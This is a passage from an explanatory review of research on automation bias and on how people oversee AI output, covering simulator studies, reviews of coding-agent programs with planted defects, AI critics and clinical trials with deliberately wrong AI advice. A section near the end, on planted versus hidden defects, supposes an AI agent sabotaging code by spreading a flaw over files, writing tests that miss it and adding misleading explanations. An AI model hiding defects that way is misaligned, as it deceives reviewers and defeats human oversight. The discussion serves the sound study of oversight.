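The strongest evidence on commission errors comes from the second of two experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). In it, 88 engineering students used the same life-support simulator, with an aid that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed its diagnosis. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours, had to pass a 45-minute test on another day, and were told before the start to always cross-check the aid.

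The researchers randomly divided the students into four groups of 22. In only two of the groups was the first diagnosis of the session wrong. Everyone then saw either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The students all expected five half-hour blocks of work, so they couldn't guess that the session was about to end and that a trick might be coming.

| Accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
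|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.5%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Seeing a single wrong diagnosis seems to have cut commission errors by more than three quarters. That is a much larger proportional drop than Skitka got by explaining automation bias, though the two tasks are too different for a close comparison. The result rests on only 11 errors, and one more in the bottom row would have made it statistically insignificant by the usual standard. Nearly all of the difference comes from the groups that saw five correct diagnoses, where people who hadn't seen a wrong diagnosis made six errors and those who had made none. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but there were too few errors to tell whether the protection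 weakens over a longer run of good advice.

The logs are better evidence here than the errors, because every student left a record for every fault. In the groups that worked for two hours, students who had met an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to test each correct diagnosis, against 92.0% for the others, and the difference lasted for the whole session. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took before accepting or rejecting a diagnosis. The researchers did not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the false alarm rate is missing here too.

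Students said they trusted the aid much less after the early failure. Their trust ratings rose again slowly as it made more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking it as much as before. A trust survey, like one given to staff who use an AI system, would therefore have been a poor guide to how carefully these students were overseeing the aid.

Everyone in the experiment had received a clear warning, but experiencing one failure had an effect that the warning did not. One difference is that the simulator gives quick and unmistakable feedback. If an operator accepts a wrong diagnosis, the repair fails, the alarm stays red, and the operator has to keep the system stable by hand until the right repair goes through. The operator learns that the aid can be wrong, what accepting a wrong diagnosis feels like, and which readings would have revealed the error. Milička and colleagues' experiment on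 AI-written text had a similar result. People learned something from seeing the answer after every guess that they did not learn from repeated guessing alone.

The share of people who accepted a false diagnosis varied widely across the Berlin experiments. It was about 74% in the study of missed alarms, 21% in the group's study of false diagnoses in training, and 43% among the students who had an aid in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment. The experiments used different faults, simulator versions and amounts of practice, so comparisons within each experiment are much more informative than any one of these figures taken as a general rate of following bad advice.

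### Looking without noticing

Training can target the right problem only if we know why people accept wrong advice. They may never look at the evidence against it, or they may look and still trust the machine more.

Skitka tested these with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer recommended shutting down the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students made this choice 18 times, with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges and for the distance to the nearest airport. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people fail to look at the gauges, rather than discounting them in favour of the computer.

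Some of the Berlin evidence supports this. In the study of missed alarms, the aid was right about the first nine faults. Over those faults, students who later rejected its false diagnosis opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for students who later accepted it. But about a fifth of those who accepted the diagnosis had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong.

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment found many more such people. It compared 42 students who had one of three versions of the aid with 14 who had none. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 18 of the 42 accepted it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. Everyone with an aid had been explicitly warned to check it, and 11 of the 18 who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it.

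Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Students who accepted it spent the same time on each reading as they had when the aid was right. This suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in, which Manzey and colleagues call a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

To test this, the researchers stopped the second experiment as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed and five had. Four of those five couldn't correctly report what they had looked at. Three of the four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was far too low. Only the fifth knew that the readings contradicted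 the aid, and he followed it anyway but could give no clear reason. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, four could not recall all of the readings they had checked.

These numbers are very small, and faulty memory could explain some of them. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who described their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" seeing signals they had expected but that had never appeared. A student might likewise have seen the low nitrogen reading, dismissed it, and then remembered it as normal. The timing data from the first experiment make inattention the better explanation, but either explanation could be true of any particular person.

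An employer can easily log whether an overseer opened the source document, but that doesn't show that the overseer checked the output against it. An employer who judged the 18 students in the first experiment by their clicks would have considered most of them diligent. Ordering people to check and monitoring them may lead them to open every document because they have to, and to read it as confirming what the machine already told them. A better test would be to ask overseers what the document says.

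This may also help explain why one failure had such a large effect in the second experiment. The students who had experienced a failure opened only about five percentage points more of the necessary readings, which seems too little to account for a fall in errors from nine to two. Perhaps they also paid more attention to what they opened. This is a guess, because Manzey and colleagues do not split the causes of error by group, and 11 errors would be too few to show much if they did.

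### Whether automation bias can be trained away

Manzey and the American psychologist Raja Parasuraman reviewed the research on over-reliance in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They also concluded that simple practice can't overcome complacency, meaning too little monitoring of an automated system. Taken at face value, these conclusions would mean that most of the training in this field is a waste of time.

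If "prevented" means "eliminated", every experiment above supports that sentence. Skitka's best-instructed students still followed more than two wrong instructions in six, and two of the 11 students who had seen the aid miss faults in training missed the next one anyway. But the sentence is wrong if it means that training makes no difference. An explanation of the bias reduced commission errors by a third, and experience of the right kind of failure reduced errors by far more.

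The simplest kinds of training seem to help least. People told that an automated aid can fail keep relying on it, even when they believe the warning. Neither an instruction to check every output nor an on-screen reminder had a clear effect. Ordinary practice may even do harm if the aid works well throughout. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students opened fewer and fewer of the useful but inessential readings as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, though they still opened most of the essential ones.

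It makes sense to read the 2010 review's sentence about training as covering instruction and routine practice, but not exposure to failures. Manzey, who co-wrote the review, seems to make the same distinction. Two years later, he and his colleagues cited it in support of their recommendation to consider experience of failures when training operators. Even for instruction and routine practice, the sentence seems overstated, given the effect of Skitka's explanation of the bias.

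Failure exposure has limited use because it works narrowly. The Berlin aid had two functions, so it could fail to report a fault or diagnose one wrongly, and a trainer could arrange an example of each in an afternoon. An AI system that drafts contracts or writes software can go wrong in far more ways than any course could cover.

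## Planted defects in code review

Programmers who review an AI agent's code have to look for subtle flaws every day. Their work is fairly easy to study because researchers can plant a defect in a short program, prove that the defect causes a wrong result, and see whether a reviewer finds it.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to do six small tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one that visibly failed, in an order that varied between participants. Participants could submit a program only if it passed some automatic tests. The silently defective programs passed unchanged, while the visibly broken ones failed with a comment that pointed to the problem. The researchers told participants at the start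 that the tests covered only basic functions and that a program could pass them and still be wrong.

One task was to calculate how much each club member owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so someone charged $50 and then refunded $50 would still owe $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. To catch the error, a participant had to read the line that handled refunds, or enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero.

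| Job | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a timetable | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Show the current state of each machine | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
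| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate labels | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Work out what members owe | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

Overall, participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Their fix rate would have been almost twice as high if all six defects had been as easy to find as the missing refunds. The study also included 72 correct programs, but Dissanayake and colleagues do not report how often participants wrongly "repaired" one, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

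Of the 43 defects that got through, only six got past someone who did nothing beyond the required tests. In 23 cases, the participant made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, the participant tested for a plausible but unrelated problem. In another five, the participant had output on the screen that proved the program wrong but didn't realise it, much like the students in the life-support simulator who opened the right readings without taking them in. In the last four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

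Most of these people were already checking, so telling them to check more carefully would have helped little. They needed to know what to test. Working programmers may not even check, because they habitually trust code that passes its tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also found this habit in interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents.

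### Better in the second round

After the first three jobs, participants saw how their programs had really done. They then did much better.

| Share of silent-defect tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| Tested a risk that followed from the job's requirements | 50.0% | 62.9% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
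| Recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| Fixed it, by any route | 27.8% | 51.4% |

People checked as often as before, but more of their checks were useful. They also became better at interpreting what they found. In round 1, four of the 15 people who produced evidence of the defect failed to recognise it, compared with one of 20 in round 2. This looks more like a gain in skill than in general suspicion. After allowing for differences between the jobs, Dissanayake and colleagues found statistically significant rises in recognising and fixing defects, but not in the two table rows above those.

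The improvement in the second round may have come from the results participants saw after the first, from practice, or from both. The results showed many participants that they had just approved a faulty program, which is the kind of failure exposure that worked best in the simulators. One participant, who had expected to pass all three jobs and failed one, said it made them think there might be a trap and check more thoroughly. But by then everyone had also practiced with the agent, the tests and this style of task on three jobs. Separating the effects of feedback and practice would require a second group that did the same six jobs but saw no results until the end, like the one in Milička and colleagues' experiment on AI-written text.

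The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the percentages suggest. The published counts imply that 12 people missed the defect in the first round and caught one in the second, while four did the reverse. If the rounds made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 13. The adjusted analysis gives stronger evidence, but it comes from one study of 36 people. And people who have learned that an experiment contains planted defects will search for them in a way they might not at work, where most programs contain none.

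### After a visible failure

The visibly broken programs allowed a second test of failure exposure, namely whether people catch more silent defects after seeing an obvious failure. Overall, participants fixed silent defects at about the same rate before the visible failure in a round (38.9%) as after it (40%).

Order within the second group seemed to matter. When the silent defect came straight after the visible failure, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct program came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9.1%). The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046) and held up when adjusted for job difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people alert for a short time, and that a single success was enough to relax them again.

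This result is doubtful, partly because only six people were in the group with the correct program in between, so two or three weak programmers could have produced most of it. Fading alertness also can't explain the size of the drop. If the effect of a failure had worn off, the catch rate should have returned to about 39%, the level of people who had not yet met a visible failure in that round, but it fell to 9%. The counts also contain a small error, because 12 and 1 make 13 of 35, or 37%, not the reported 40%. The result is worth testing again with more people, but it is too weak to base a training schedule on.

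The lack of an overall effect is easier to understand. In the visible failures, the automatic tests caught and displayed the problem. This may have taught people that the tests work, when they needed to learn that a program can pass and still be wrong. Similarly, in the Berlin simulator, people who had seen an aid miss faults didn't get better at spotting its false diagnoses.

### Confidence, time and skill

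Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so their confidence ratings would have been little help in choosing which programs to check again. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence on the silently defective programs barely fell after participants saw their results, from 4.17 in the first round to 4.09 in the second, even though many of them had learned that their confidence was misplaced.

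Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked the code was a better way to tell whether they had caught the defect. They rated their thoroughness an average of 4.14 out of 5 when they caught it and 3.49 when they missed it. The ratings were useful mainly for comparing reviews by the same person, because some people rate everything highly.

Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time repairing the program once they knew it was wrong, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among students who used a tool that suggests code as they type. Students who accepted more suggestions did worse on questions that tested whether they were paying attention, and those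 who spent longer on suggestions did better. This is also a correlation, and it could mean that better students read more slowly.

Programming skill predicted success. Self-described beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, whereas the freelancers who could recognise AI-written articles were all frequent users of language models. People who delegate work to an agent every day, but never find out which of the programs they accepted were wrong, don't get practice at finding defects. Organisations choosing people to oversee a coding agent should probably give more weight to programming skill than to how often someone has used an agent.

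A larger experiment also measured false alarms. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, lines of code stating what must be true of a short function's result. Half the assertions were wrong. The programmers spotted 49% of the wrong ones and also rejected 26% of the correct ones, a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 for both kinds of judgement. None had training for the task, so these figures are a baseline that a course would have to beat.

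### Telling reviewers what to look for

Reviewers often miss a flaw they know enough to find, because they are thinking about something else. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 developers to do an ordinary review of code for managing staff holidays. Eighty of them, chosen at random, received code open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program runs them. The other 66 received code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from trusting user input, but SQL injection is a textbook example.

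| | SQL injection | Unchecked number |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the ordinary review | 52 of 80 (65%) | 14 of 66 (21%) |
| Found after a warning, by those who had missed it | 13 of 28 (46%) | 7 of 52 (13%) |

The warning told developers only that the code contained a vulnerability, not what it was or where. Several who then found it said they had at first been checking whether the code was correct and well written. Because everyone got the warning, some of the extra catches may have come from rereading the code. The warning may also have made developers less likely to notice other bugs. Braz and colleagues had planted an ordinary bug in the same code, and about half the developers had missed it, but nobody reported it in the second review.

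*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up experiment, included the comparison group that the earlier study lacked. It randomly assigned 150 developers to four sets of instructions for reviewing the same code. The code had two flaws: an error message that wrote users' passwords to a log file, and the use of MD5, an outdated method of scrambling passwords that attackers can break.

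| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist for this code | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

One request to look for security problems raised the share of flaws that developers found from 12% to 54%, or by a factor of about four and a half, taking both flaws together. The paper describes developers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability after the request, but that figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of finding a flaw divided by the chance of missing it).

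Braz and colleagues do not report false alarms, and nobody reviewed a version of the code without the flaws. Still, suspicion alone can't explain the result, because a developer had to identify the particular flaw to get credit for a catch, which is harder than calling a passage of text AI-written. But the instruction could also have led developers to report many security problems that didn't exist, and a programmer would then have to check each one.

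This instruction probably worked because it named a kind of problem, unlike Skitka's order to verify every message, which had no clear effect. A general instruction to check leaves people to decide what to check, and in the experiment with the coding agent they often chose badly. An instruction to look for security problems prompts them to use knowledge they already have. Developers who did not get the instruction and missed the password in the log most often said they had been thinking about other things. Those who got the instruction and still missed MD5 mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, which a reminder can't provide.

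An organisation can therefore raise its catch rate for a known kind of flaw with very little effort, by giving developers a one-sentence reminder to look for it. It has to know the kind in advance, though, and probably has to repeat the reminder. The experiment tested developers on a single review straight after they read the reminder, and one sentence is unlikely to permanently change what they look for.

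### Checklists, reading methods and courses

The checklists had no measurable benefit over the simple instruction, even when the seven items were specific to this code and pointed to both flaws. About two in five of the developers who had a checklist said it helped. Others read it only after finishing the review or ignored it, and some who missed MD5 did not know it was unsafe. A checklist can remind people to check whether the encryption is strong enough, but they still need to know how to judge that.

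Other experiments on checklists had mixed results. Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading*, found no significant difference between students with and without a checklist in how many planted defects they found, how long they took or how many false alarms they raised. Braz and colleagues cite another experiment in which students with a checklist caught more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explicit Review Strategies Improve Code Review Performance?*, gave 70 people a plain checklist, a step-by-step checklist or neither, and found no strong link between guidance and performance. Wurzel Gonçalves told the Swiss research magazine Horizons that a simple checklist is better for complex code, because step-by-step guidance restricts how people work. Most participants in the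 2022 study had little experience of code review, so professionals might respond differently.

Software engineers have also taught reviewers specific reading methods. In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the viewpoint of someone who will use the document, such as the person who has to write tests from it. *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several experiments with students and professional developers in which reviewers found more defects with this method than with checklists or other methods. Most of these experiments used requirements documents, which describe in ordinary language what a program should do. A reading method can also reduce false alarms. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) compared two methods of looking for security problems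 in requirements documents. Reviewers reported an average of 1.7 false defects with the new method and 5.4 with an older perspective-based one.

This is encouraging, because a reviewer who reads as a tester has to ask what input would prove the program wrong, and most participants in the coding agent experiment failed at that step. But nobody seems to have tested whether teaching perspective-based reading helps people oversee such an agent.

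The closest thing to a proper training experiment is about 20 years old. *The impact of training-by-examples on inspection performance using two laboratory experiments* (Chowdhury and Land, 2004) studied whether examples could teach people to inspect software. A later experiment built on this work and divided 86 people into four groups. One had no training, and the other three learned the steps of an inspection. Of those three, one then practised and another studied worked examples. Practice and worked examples both looked very promising and had no effect on false alarms, though it was unclear which was better. If the result holds for AI-written code, a course that only explains how to review would leave out the most useful part of the training, which is practice or worked examples.

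Evidence on security courses is much weaker. In the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues, developers who had taken one were more likely to find the flaws, but the link was no longer significant after controlling for other differences between developers, such as how often they reviewed code. People who choose security courses may already be more interested in security. In the 2022 experiment, having taken a course was not significantly related to finding either flaw. Testing whether courses help would take an experiment that sends a random half of the developers on one and then tests everyone on planted vulnerabilities. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022), the plan for an experiment on security reviews, says that earlier studies of this kind either didn't mention training their participants or didn't train them.

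### Giving reviewers an AI critic instead

An organisation could also spend the money on a second AI system that points out defects to the reviewer. In an early attempt at this, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on mistakes in ChatGPT's code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). They compared it with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did.

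The critics also reported far more nonexistent bugs than people did. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than contractors without it. McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many comments CriticGPT made. When it made more, it reported more real bugs and more nonexistent ones, the same trade-off a human reviewer makes by becoming more suspicious.

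AI help doesn't always lead reviewers to catch more defects. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers, nearly all of them working professionals. Some started from scratch and others from a review by ChatGPT. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted problems. ChatGPT's reviews had already pointed out 42% on average, so the developers who had one added very little of their own. They concentrated on the lines it had commented on and found fewer problems elsewhere, and these omissions in effect cancelled out the benefit of the AI review. Reviews also took longer on average with ChatGPT's help (56 minutes, compared with 42 without), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

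Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the AI's. That seems sensible, because an AI review can only add to what a person finds if the person has looked properly first. It also means the reviewer's unaided skill still matters.

Both experiments used GPT-4, and models have improved a lot since. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) still tested ChatGPT-4, which raised only 10% of the problems that human reviewers had reported in 240 proposed code changes. About 40% of its other comments were useful. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested much newer models from several companies on a small set of planted bugs. The models caught anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending mainly on how much specialist knowledge a bug required. In a function that estimated a rate between known values,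 one model flagged an unrelated point about sorting in all five attempts and marked the faulty method as correct. So newer models can still fail in the same way as the participants who tested for the wrong risk.

In the experiment on assertions, AI explanations gave no overall benefit. Programmers judged assertions less accurately with poor explanations than with good ones, and felt more confident with a poor explanation than with none.

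None of these studies had a comparison group that got training instead of an AI tool, so an employer with a fixed budget can't tell from them which would catch more defects. Experience inside companies doesn't answer that question either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company, and those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of code. Perhaps the tools don't help much, or perhaps the most overloaded teams adopt them.

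### Planted defects and hidden ones

People planted most of these flaws for the experiments or chose them from a model's ordinary mistakes. No AI model in these studies deliberately hid a defect, so the catch rates are limited evidence about sabotage.

Experimenters want flaws that some people find and others miss, since a flaw that nobody can find is useless for comparing groups. Braz and colleagues adjusted their code after trial runs and judged the flaws neither trivial nor too difficult. A saboteur would prefer a flaw that nobody finds. In the experiment with the coding agent, a saboteur would have chosen the timetable defect, which 11 of 12 people missed, over the missing refunds. In the 2021 security experiment, a saboteur would have chosen the unchecked number. Even after the warning, only 21 of 66 developers had found that flaw, compared with 65 of 80 for SQL injection.

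McAleese and colleagues came closest to studying deliberate concealment. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and asked them to confirm that an AI critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find, and more serious on average, than ChatGPT's own mistakes that a reviewer had already caught. So planted bugs aren't necessarily easier to find than natural ones. But the comparison couldn't include natural mistakes that nobody had caught, which may be the hardest to find. The contractors were also trying to get bugs past an AI critic, not a trained human reviewer.

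The contractors edited short pieces of code and didn't control everything else the reviewer saw. An agent that wanted to hide a defect could spread it over several files, write tests that don't trigger it, and add an explanation that makes the code look correct. Some programmers became more confident after reading poor explanations, which suggests that a misleading explanation could work, although nobody had written those explanations to deceive them.

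The flaws were also common. In the experiment with the coding agent, a third of the programs had a silent defect and another third failed visibly. A real saboteur might plant one flaw among thousands of sound changes, and people are worse at finding rare targets. For all these reasons, 51% is not an estimate of how much sabotage a practised reviewer would stop.

The comparisons between groups should carry over to sabotaged code better than the detection rates will. Working out what input would prove a program wrong is a method that doesn't depend on who put the flaw there. A reminder to look for a particular kind of flaw, however, helps only if the saboteur has chosen that kind.

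## Clinical trials with deliberately wrong AI advice

A doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis usually can't test it the way a programmer can test an AI's code, by running it on a new input. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. To study how well doctors check AI advice, medical researchers have given them advice that was deliberately wrong. In one trial, every doctor had first taken a course on AI.

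### The Lahore trial

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual reference sources.

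The researchers randomly chose 22 of the doctors to receive recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases. The other 22 received the original recommendations. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

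Three doctors then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Under the scoring plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final choice, and sensible next steps.

| Average over all cases | Original advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted gap (95% confidence interval) |
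|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the second group's six cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points means the second group scored about 23 points lower on the other three. And according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT at all, so its errors can't have misled the rest.

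But no group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether doctors in the second group did worse than they would have done alone. The gap compares bad advice with good advice, and some of it may reflect the help that the second group missed on three cases.

### Harm after training

Wrong advice still did harm after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so its results don't show how much harm the training prevented, if any. The course halved the damage if untrained doctors would have lost 28 points, but made no difference if they would have lost 14. It might even have increased the damage by making doctors keener to use ChatGPT.

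As Sánchez notes, the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective. Some people have nevertheless read it as proof that training is useless. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, concluded that "This isn't an education problem" and blamed the 14-point loss on exposure to AI, although both groups had access to the AI.

The trial is evidence against treating a certificate in AI literacy as a sufficient safeguard, but only for one kind of course. The registry entry lists hands-on practice in writing prompts and evaluating content as a requirement. It doesn't mention practice on planted errors, which resembles the exposure to failures that worked best in the simulators. The course was also general, rather than focused on the particular mistakes of a particular system.

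ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than in most studies because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. The error rate is a bigger worry because half of one group's cases contained a serious error, and doctors who saw errors that often at work would presumably become suspicious or stop using the tool.

### Wrong advice from any source

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that the effect resembles what happens when doctors encounter any wrong information. If so, the trial measured how doctors respond to bad advice in general, and calling the result automation bias is misleading.

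The trial can't rule this out, because no group received the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. The available evidence supports the objection. In an experiment Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

A misdiagnosed patient is harmed just as much even if a human colleague could have caused the same mistake. But the objection does matter for training. Much of an AI-literacy course explains how language models work, which may not help if the difficulty lies in taking advice from anyone. A habit such as writing down one's own diagnosis before seeing the advice might then help more, and would also protect against a colleague's mistakes.

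### When the sources seem to agree

Another precaution is to check the sources that an AI cites. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to do this. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA with the sources it cited. The doctors judged whether each source supported CORA's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right, and could then change their own answer.

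CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones. The abandoned answers were concentrated in cases where the doctor thought the sources supported CORA.

| | No source seemed to support CORA | At least one source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
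| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

So checking the sources helped doctors accept good advice, but it may also have led them to accept bad advice. These doctors had looked at the source and come away more convinced. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which sources looked supportive, so a doctor already persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the source generously. Either way, telling doctors to check the sources would not have been enough.

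### Whether experience protects

Many clinicians have years of training in the task itself, even if they know little about AI. If that training protects them from wrong advice, a hospital might do better to teach more radiology rather than AI literacy.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast-imaging findings. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

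| Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at such cases would see hardly any difference between novices and the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the novices, though they still got over half of the images wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also significantly more likely to follow the system when it rated an image as more worrying than it was.

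Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so the figure for that group is imprecise. Like the Lahore trial, the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the drop may come from losing useful help. Sánchez points out that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that mistakes in the experiment had no consequences for patients.

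A newer simulation found much stronger protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Every case had one version with a reasonable estimate and one with a misleading one, and the researchers randomly assigned which version each resident saw. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast radiology rotation.

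Misleading estimates cut the share of cases that the junior residents managed correctly from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the senior residents' share barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In cancer cases, where a misleading estimate understated the risk, the juniors' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The seniors also noticed that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was misleading, whereas the juniors' fell only from 4 to 3.

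The fourth- and fifth-year residents resisted bad advice better than radiologists with 15 years' experience, probably in part because the residents read written reports rather than images. Someone had already found and described the abnormality, so a resident who knew the guidelines could see that the AI's figure contradicted the description. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study had to judge the image itself, where the evidence against a wrong suggestion is less explicit. The misleading estimates shown to the residents were also at least 33 percentage points away from the reasonable ones, which may have made them easier to notice.

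Specific knowledge of the task seems to matter more than age. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, by Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 210 German nurses and doctors judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of chronic wounds had softened from moisture. They assessed six images unaided and six with an AI's suggestions, half of which were wrong. Nobody had told them that the suggestions could be wrong. Age made no difference, but people without certified wound-care training agreed with 45.8% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 29.1% for people with it. After the researchers allowed for profession, skill on the unaided images and other differences, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained.

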